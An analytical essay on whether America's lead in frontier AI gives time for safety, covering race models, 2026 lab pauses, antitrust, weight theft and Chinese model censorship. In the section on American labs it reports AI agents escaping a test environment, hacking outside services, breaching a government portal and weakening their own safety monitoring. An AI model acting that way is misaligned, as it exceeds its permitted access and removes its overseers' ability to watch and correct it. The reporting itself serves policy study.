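Most estimates from 2026 put the American lead at three to eight months. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorts plans for keeping AI under control by how much time they allow. The most ambitious allows ten years and needs strong international cooperation. In another, the US government secures one to three years. A company relying on its own lead would have two to nine months, and Greenblatt expects it to hand the work over to AI systems quickly and perhaps clumsily. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which plans for a leader one to twelve months ahead, warns that this would not ensure a high degree of safety.

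Amodei also wants more time than the lead provides. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Waiting that long would use up the whole American lead unless China slowed down too.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act on their own. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. If he is right, a developer with a lead should wait to slow down until its models are dangerous enough to learn from. But a company that doesn't want to slow down can always claim that its models haven't reached that point.

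### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of the link between leads and safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

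A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it first and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is enmity, or how much each team minds losing. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, that they know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader chooses safety level *s*. To overtake, the second team must make up the gap by being less careful, so its own safety level has to fall just below *s* − Δ. Its two choices are worth:

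Accepting defeat: *s* × (1 − *e*)

Overtaking: just under *s* − Δ

The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as:

*s* − Δ ≤ *s* × (1 − *e*), or *s* ≤ Δ ÷ *e*

The leader wants as much safety as it can have while staying ahead, so it chooses Δ ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1. This is the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give. Some examples:

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
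|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |

A lead of 0.3 means that the leader could set its safety level 0.3 higher than the second team's and still draw level with it. It does not represent a number of months. The formula gives the most hopeful version of the result. In the first row, the leader might have to settle for a safety level as low as 0.3 if it expected the second team to take risks that were against that team's own interests.

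Supporters of an American lead can point to the last two rows, where doubling the lead cuts the chance of disaster from 70% to 40%. People who think the race is the danger can point to the first two, where the lead stays the same but the risk rises because losing matters more to the teams. The first and last rows have the same risk, so a policy that doubled both the lead and the enmity would leave the risk unchanged.

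The model gives both teams the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the second team's, because that team decides whether to overtake. So if the teams are countries, America's safety margin depends on how much Beijing fears losing. Telling the world that the first country with superintelligence will dominate the rest probably increases that fear, while a promise to share the benefits would reduce it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same idea to companies. It extends the model so that developers commit in advance to giving away part of any enormous profits.

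The model also assumes that the leader will spend its whole lead on safety, because a disaster would destroy its prize. A real company may underestimate the danger or expect others to suffer most of the damage.

### What changes when rivals can respond

In the 2013 model, teams choose their safety level once, and they are safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is, because a team that knows it has a close rival takes more risks. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows even its own capability and 67% if each knows both.

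*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy. In its model, companies watch each other over time and can respond, and research by any of them adds to a shared risk of disaster. They may therefore agree to go slowly, each knowing that the others will speed up if it cheats. But a company's newest abilities stay hidden until it puts them into use. The longer that delay, the bigger the lead a company can build by cheating before its rivals react, and the more tempting it is to cheat.

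The level of danger also matters. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a related model by Drew Fudenberg and Koh, in which two companies can keep racing indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Companies that agree the danger is great may therefore slow down even if neither has a lead.

These results weaken the case that a secret lead would make AI safer. If American laboratories hide their best models, it becomes harder for anyone, including other American laboratories, to trust a slowdown. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to increase secrecy and make cooperation on safety research harder. Placing outside inspectors in each company would help by shortening the time a company could cheat undetected.

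### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* reports that OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring.

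OpenAI said its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack. It had also judged that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its policy committed it to pausing development at that level. According to Fortune, the pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped any development for safety reasons.

OpenAI paused work a second time from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This time it stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models. It said the decision hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

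The pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop for a while and stay near the front, but weaker evidence that a lead explains why they happened. Karpf (2026) wrote that September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was winning the race and beating OpenAI. If so, OpenAI stopped even though it was behind an American rival. An alarming accident and a written commitment seem to have mattered more than a comfortable lead.

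Anthropic's slowdown fits the safety-margin argument better, because the company had a larger lead and says no incident forced it to act. Amodei described several voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its model weights and improve the model's behaviour. The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable.

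Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’*, adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work and had stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until it improved its safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay, which suggests that investors did not see the delay as a disaster, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

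A developer can also use a lead for safety work without pausing development. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing that OpenAI needs for monitoring at 20%. If OpenAI's computing power grew as fast as the world's did in 2025, about two and a half times a year, the company would take about ten weeks to add that much.

### A 60-to-90-day wait

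Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, gives his recommended wait as 60 to 90 days and links Anthropic's much shorter one to pressure from investors. If every day of waiting cost a day of the lead, the delays would use up:

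| Delay | Days | Share of a three-month lead | Share of an eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | 14 | 15% | 6% |
| OpenAI's September pause | About 11 | 12% | 5% |
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 | 15% | 6% |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least 42 | 46% | 17% |
| Amodei's proposal, shorter wait | 60 | 66% | 25% |
| Amodei's proposal, longer wait | 90 | 99% | 37% |

On most estimates of its lead, the United States could wait once and stay ahead, but the waiting period would apply to each new frontier model. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a future in which self-improving AI passes through six more generations. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540 days, longer than any current estimate of the lead. At 14 days each, they would total only 84, which helps explain why Häggström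 finds Anthropic's offer hopelessly inadequate.

A day of waiting should cost less than a day of the lead, however, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose that the new model would let them work *k* times as fast as the old one. The share of each waiting day that they lose is:

1 − 1 ÷ *k*

If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 60-day wait sets progress back by only 20 days. If it makes research three times as fast, the wait sets progress back by 40 days. With an eight-month lead and six generations of models, the United States could wait 60 days each time and stay ahead until each new model roughly tripled the speed of research. With 90-day waits, it would lose its lead once each model made research about 1.8 times as fast. The wait therefore uses up more of the lead when self-improvement is fast, which is the situation it is meant to control.

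If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers might too. *America First* argues that developers of open models depend partly on American progress, so slower progress at the American frontier would probably slow them. The argument is plausible for progress that comes from distillation, because outsiders cannot distil a model that a laboratory has not released. It is less convincing for progress that comes from Chinese research.

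Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's main advantage over China is having nine times as much AI compute, rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI does more of the research, the extra chips should let the United States regain time lost to a slowdown. Parrack considers three ways this could fail: China might pool its chips while American companies kept theirs apart, export controls might fail during the slowdown, or the United States might misjudge its lead and fall behind. Pooling is a serious problem for the argument, because the nine-to-one figure compares whole countries and no American company controls all of the country's chips.

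Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, rejects giving up any of the American lead and opposes the September proposal, arguing that it would help China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, instead agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back.

### Competition among American laboratories

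A lead over China gives an American company little safety margin if another American company is right behind it. In the race model, the leader's safety depends on its distance from the second team, whatever country that team is in. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. An American company that waited 90 days could remain ahead of every Chinese developer and still fall behind OpenAI or Google.

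More competitors make this worse, because the two best teams are then likely to be closer together. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and every team knows the others', the average chance of disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model is:

| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| 1 | 67% | 83% |

Many later models leave this out by treating the race as a contest between two equal players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses two such players to represent the United States and China, but lists the absence of private companies and smaller states among its limitations.

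OpenAI's policy shows how a rival's behaviour can lower a company's standards. Its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed. The rule is understandable because holding back does less good once a similar system is available elsewhere, but it makes OpenAI's precautions depend on those of its least careful serious competitor. The same policy led OpenAI to pause in August, so written rules can also make a company more cautious.

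Some researchers in the industry think competition is taking priority over safety. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked on the initial training of models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and said neither company was acting responsibly. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but does not think a company preparing to sell shares should decide how fast the industry moves.

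Amodei argues that a leading company can also improve its competitors' behaviour, which he calls a "race to the top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that a leading company has more influence but also makes the whole field move faster. Mowshowitz replies that a company can set a good example from second place, and that Anthropic's standards are still far too low for the danger.

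The published accidents support the critics, since they happened while American companies held the lead. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In June, one agent broke into an Australian government portal for health-insurance data, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two later cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. eWeek notes that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models reached real organisations' systems during tests.

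These incidents show that a national lead of several months did not make American laboratories careful enough, although they do not show that the laboratories would be just as careless if China were level with them. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the cases, because other developers can learn from them.

The lead has not made Congress or the states much more willing to regulate, either. Transformer quotes an essay against AI safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen calls a Chinese victory the greatest risk of AI. Opponents of SB 1047, the California safety bill, made a similar case in 2024, when the lead was at its widest. If they cited the threat from China even then, a slightly longer lead is unlikely to stop them.

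### Acting together without breaking the law

American companies could use the national lead for safety if they all slowed down together. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough.

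OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and making the first check a test of how well people can monitor the model. It has not said where the first limit should be or what would count as passing. It wants limits because even a perfectly obedient AI might be too far beyond human understanding for people to control (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

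American antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree to delay their models. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. A company may delay a model on its own, but if several agree to do so, customers can argue that they are conspiring to withhold a better product.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Public statements are not necessarily an agreement, and a court may see these as political speech. Even so, the threat of a long and expensive case gives companies a reason to talk less to one another about safety.

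Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most experts who answered a question about a formal exemption opposed it but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable because an exemption for safety could also protect companies that wanted to keep prices high or keep out new competitors.

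A law would avoid most of the problem, because companies that obey the same rule have not made a deal with each other. Amodei's outline for such a law also includes outside evaluators with employee-level access and government power to block dangerous training. A law could apply to every American frontier developer at once, so none would fall behind its American rivals by complying. It could not bind Chinese companies in China, so the size of the national lead would still matter.

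### Protecting the model weights

A thief who copied a finished model's weights could erase a lead overnight. The 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek's V3, for example, take up about 671 gigabytes if each is stored in 8 bits. That fits on one portable drive. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, copying it would take:

671 × 8 ÷ 1 ≈ 5,400 seconds, or about an hour and a half

If the laboratory limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the copy would take about six days, giving its guards much longer to notice. Parekh reports that Anthropic has moved its most sensitive models to restricted computing clusters and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. The number of fixes is impressive, but it also suggests how many weaknesses a leading laboratory can have.

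Longer testing may increase the risk of theft. A model that a company holds back for 90 days is more powerful and more valuable to thieves than anything on sale, and they have 90 days to steal it before its release. Outside evaluators reduce the risk that a company hides a problem, but each one with access to the systems is another person a foreign intelligence service could recruit. Companies therefore need better security from the first day of a pause.

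A thief would still need chips to run the model. China's chip shortage would limit how many copies it could run, so the export controls would still have some effect after a theft. They would not stop a hostile state from running a few thousand copies for hacking, or from removing the safeguards and training the model further.

Developers have too little reason to pay for this protection, because a theft would harm the whole country. Anthropic has proposed legal security requirements for model weights and a duty to report serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports that in July Anthropic blamed unauthorised distillation for how quickly Chinese developers were closing the gap. Stronger security for model weights would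 not prevent distillation.

### Safety practice at Chinese laboratories

The case for an American lead is stronger if Chinese developers are less careful, and in some respects they are. Anthropic's paper reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and that none had published tests of whether their models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. When CAISI used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. An independent assessment in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests about CBRN weapons far less often than American frontier models.

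Anthropic competes with these companies and chose which results to cite, but other organisations did the testing. The bigger weakness is that the results are old, and Moonshot and DeepSeek have both released stronger models since then. Anthropic also says that a growing number of Chinese researchers are worried about safety, though it does not think Chinese laboratories have caught up with American practice.

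The tests mostly measure whether a model helps people do harm. They provide little evidence about whether a developer could lose control of its own agents. The best-documented cases of this in 2026 involved American developers, which may be because American companies have the most capable agents and publish more about their failures. The lack of similar reports from China is not good evidence that Chinese laboratories are safer.

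If a Chinese company took the lead and kept its present practices, the world's most capable model would probably have weaker protection against misuse. Many Chinese models are also open-weight, so users can remove their safeguards. An American lead only delays the arrival of highly capable models with weak protection, because a Chinese model with similar abilities is likely to follow within months.

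An American lead is useful if people use the time to prepare for equally capable models that anyone can download. Seven months could let software makers fix their security flaws before criminals get a model equally good at finding them, provided that American laboratories give the software makers early access to their strongest models. Firefox's developers used Mythos Preview to fix flaws in this way. A seven-month lead would help less against biological weapons, because developing, testing and distributing a new vaccine usually takes longer.

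## Whether the leading country decides how AI is used

Supporters of an American lead hope it will allow time to make AI safe. They also expect the leading country to decide what people use AI for, which is why so many of them fear an authoritarian government taking the lead. A lead could give a country this influence in several ways. Its laws bind its own AI companies, and those companies write the terms their customers accept. Its models carry political assumptions abroad. Its products may become technical standards, and its armed forces and police can use new AI capabilities before those of other countries.

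Some of these advantages go to the country with the best models. Others go to whichever country has the largest market, gives its models away or is most willing to regulate.

### What the law requires

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, so most of the rules written for American developers come from the states. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents. It barely regulates how customers use the models.

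China regulates content much more directly. Its 2023 Interim Measures require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A company must pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to the research institute CEIAS. Since September 2025, a separate rule has required AI-made content to carry a visible label and a hidden one in the file.

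| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| General statute on frontier AI | None | None, but binding national rules on public AI services |
| Government check before release | None required by federal statute | Security assessment and registration for many public services |
| Political content | The Constitution protects most political speech | Must uphold "core socialist values" |
| Labels on AI-made content | Some state rules | Visible and hidden labels nationwide |
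| Catastrophic risks | State rules on safety plans and incident reports | Mostly voluntary frameworks |

The European Union trails the United States and China in AI, but its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model there, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. A large market can therefore impose rules without leading in AI. The United States has imposed few rules despite its lead, and its strongest influence over how foreigners use AI comes from its chip controls, which don't depend on having the best model.

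### Terms of use and open weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can close the account of anyone who breaks its terms, but if it publishes the weights, it can only threaten to sue. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool from Meta's Llama, although Meta's licence prohibited military use. Meta called the use unauthorised but could not take the model back.

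Safety features are just as hard to enforce. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimates that removing such safeguards takes a few thousand dollars of computing. The committee also cites public reports that an attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean banks in the autumn, a use that neither the Chinese nor the US government chose.

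### Political censorship in Chinese models

Chinese models reflect their government's politics. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, up to 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time. One Chinese model falsely described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese expert on nuclear weapons technology.

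Pan and Xu considered whether Chinese training data could explain the difference. If it did, the Chinese models should behave much better in English, but switching language mattered less than switching from a Chinese model to an American one. The gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so weak technology doesn't explain it either. Government rules are the most likely cause, although the study can't prove it. Three of the four Chinese models also date from 2023.

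The effect of language varies by model. CAISI found that answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. An English-speaking customer might therefore notice few of them.

Downloading DeepSeek's R1 does not remove its censorship. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, ran the model privately and collected about 10,000 English prompts that it censored but three American models did not treat as unsafe. R1 answered 97% of these prompts with a stock response favourable to China instead of refusing. The researchers kept only prompts that triggered censorship, so the total doesn't show how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

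Tests that count refusals can miss this kind of answer. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, paired questions about China with similar Western ones, such as Tiananmen Square with the 1970 Kent State shootings. Across three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell from 25% to zero while the answers became more slanted. The test used only 32 sensitive prompts, and an AI model scored the slant. In a related check, AI judges reported political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did. But *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes the same pattern in models that read images, including pictures of protests.

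A skilled developer can undo much of the censorship. Frank measured how a model's internal activity differed between sensitive and neutral questions, then subtracted that difference while the model was answering. Three of the four models he tried gave accurate answers, but the fourth often substituted the wrong historical events. CTGT, an AI company, distilled a new model from DeepSeek V4 Flash. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's model denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the new one acknowledged it. CTGT tested only one pair of models. Most users will not modify a model to remove its censorship.

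The effect of the censorship depends on the task. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) recorded only 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts by Chinese models to answer financial questions. The effect on political writing is much larger. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked models to write social media posts. All the Chinese models except GLM-5.2 were 55 to 78 percentage points less willing to make factual criticisms of China than harmless political claims. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek also inserted Chinese propaganda into answers about Estonian security, according to the think tank CEPA.

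American models also reflect some of the Chinese government's views. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a study in *Nature*, found that commercial models described China's leaders and institutions more favourably when asked in Chinese. Models learn partly from Chinese state media, and critical writing is scarcer because censors have removed it. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI models can’t hallucinate away Chinese censorship*, names GPT-4o and Claude Opus among the models affected. A government can therefore influence models it neither builds nor regulates, and an American lead in AI would not prevent this.

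### Chinese models in American companies

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The report compares the trend to small American carriers' purchases of Huawei telephone equipment. The carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

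The chairmen examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models that handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families and thinks one of them would take six months to replace, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, drew criticism in March for building its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model.

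The committees call the three cases "illustrative, not exhaustive", and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no accusation of lawbreaking in the parts it reviewed. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing, so such use is hard to track through spending. The committees acknowledge that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

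The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A telephone network needs spare parts and updates from its maker, while a downloaded model keeps working if its developer disappears. But a company that wants the next version could still become dependent on the developer. The chairmen point to new licences that require some large customers to negotiate separate terms, and to reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

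The models' politics seem a smaller problem for a company like Airbnb. If its assistant refused as often as the Chinese models in the financial test, the number of refusals would be:

80,000 × 18 ÷ 23,736 ≈ 61 exchanges a day

Travel questions may be riskier than financial ones. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for advice on visiting a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. Still, Airbnb decides what its assistant does and can test it for such failures.

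In August, before the inquiry had finished, Chinese experts told the state newspaper Global Times that it was politically motivated and would raise costs for American companies and consumers (*US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash*, 2026). Jane Horvath, a lawyer and former chief privacy officer at Apple, told Albergotti that CTGT's results called into question whether banning the models made sense. Officials also fear hidden back doors, but Albergotti notes that nobody has produced solid evidence of one. The chairmen's main remedy, an American open-weight model as good and as cheap as the Chinese ones, would reduce dependence without making American companies pay more.

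### Ding's history of great powers

Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) suggests that who uses AI models matters more than who builds them. Ding argues that countries gained more by spreading a general-purpose technology, one with uses across the whole economy, than by dominating new industries, which is how many historians explain the rise of great powers. In his account, spreading the technology depended on having enough people with the skills to apply it.

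Ding tests the argument on three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain benefited from a large supply of mechanics who could install and adapt machinery, while its rivals had excellent scientists but fewer such mechanics. In the second, Germany dominated synthetic dyes, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries. In the third, Japan overtook American companies in consumer electronics and memory chips, but its economy did not overtake America's, though many people expected it to. Ding credits the faster spread of computers through American business, helped by universities that trained many more software engineers.

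If Ding is right, a Chinese model that makes an American company more productive strengthens the United States, and losing the lead in frontier models would matter less than failing to use them.

Ding's three cases are a small sample, and AI may not fit the pattern. A company in 2026 can ask an AI agent to write much of the software that connects the agent to its business, while a factory owner in 1890 needed engineers to rebuild the production line around new machines. If AI supplies the skills needed to adopt it, the step that was slow in Ding's cases becomes much faster. Managers would still have to change how people work, and hospitals and banks would still have to satisfy regulators. Ding's theory also explains economic power better than military power, since one new weapon can matter before the technology behind it has spread.

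### Technical standards

Companies that sell popular products can set standards without help from their government. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to other software and data. OpenAI and Google adopted it within months, and so did large Chinese companies such as Alibaba. This is good evidence that a leading company can shape how AI products work, but the protocol does not determine what they are used for, since it connects a model to a hospital's records or a police database equally well.

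A country can also influence standards without leading in frontier AI. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies were drafting facial-recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency whose standards many developing countries adopt. Those companies had experience selling surveillance equipment and were willing to do the committee work.

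### Surveillance in China

China built much of its surveillance system while it trailed the United States in AI. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app used in Xinjiang and reported in 2019 that the system behind it flagged people for behaviour such as using too much electricity. The *New York Times* reported in 2020 that a computing centre used for surveillance in the region ran on chips from the American companies Intel and Nvidia.

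In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and three co-authors found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. In a second paper, they counted 201 Chinese deals to export facial recognition, against 128 American ones. China's lead in this market came from domestic demand, and an American lead in chatbots did not prevent it.

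Amodei fears that governments will use AI to read everyone's messages, and this might not take a frontier model. Chip controls might limit the most advanced uses, but simple monitoring is cheap. Suppose that China's 1.1 billion internet users each send 50 messages a day and that each message contains 20 tokens. In a month, the police would have to process:

1.1 billion × 50 × 20 × 30 = 33 trillion tokens

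DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed about 85 trillion tokens in a month on OpenRouter alone. These message numbers are invented. A small model would make many mistakes, but a government that cares more about intimidation than accuracy might accept them.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American military got early access to Claude, one of the leading AI models, but later disagreed with its maker, Anthropic, over how to use it. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and it refused.

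On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the reasons given in court. Officials said Anthropic could alter the model's safeguards and feared it might disable its software. They cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation abroad. Media reports in the court record linked that exchange to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

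Two courts reached different conclusions about two separate designations. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government in California, finding "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Under her ruling, the Pentagon may stop buying Claude but may not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

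On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, under a broader 2018 law. The majority held that a company can create a supply-chain risk without any bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

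On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

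### Who holds the power at home

Both sides in this dispute have a reasonable complaint. Voters did not elect Anthropic's managers, and a military that depends on a company's approval could lose a tool during an operation. But if the defence secretary can exclude any supplier that sets limits, companies that need government business will stop setting them.

A rule allowing "any lawful use" of AI also protects the public only as well as the law does. American agencies can buy location records and other personal data from brokers, often without a warrant, and AI could combine them into detailed profiles of millions of people. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban them. The department can also rewrite the directive.

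The national interest and the public interest can differ. A lead in AI might make the United States stronger abroad while giving most of the new power to the few companies that own most of the computing capacity and to the officials who can pressure them. Americans would share in the economic gains only through jobs, investments, taxes and cheaper services, and some could lose their jobs to AI.

Americans still have ways to resist their government that people in China lack. Anthropic could publicly refuse the government, sue it and win in one court. But a court decides only the case before it, and a company can drop its own limits when it needs a contract. A statute limiting surveillance and autonomous weapons would bind the Pentagon no matter which company supplied the model.
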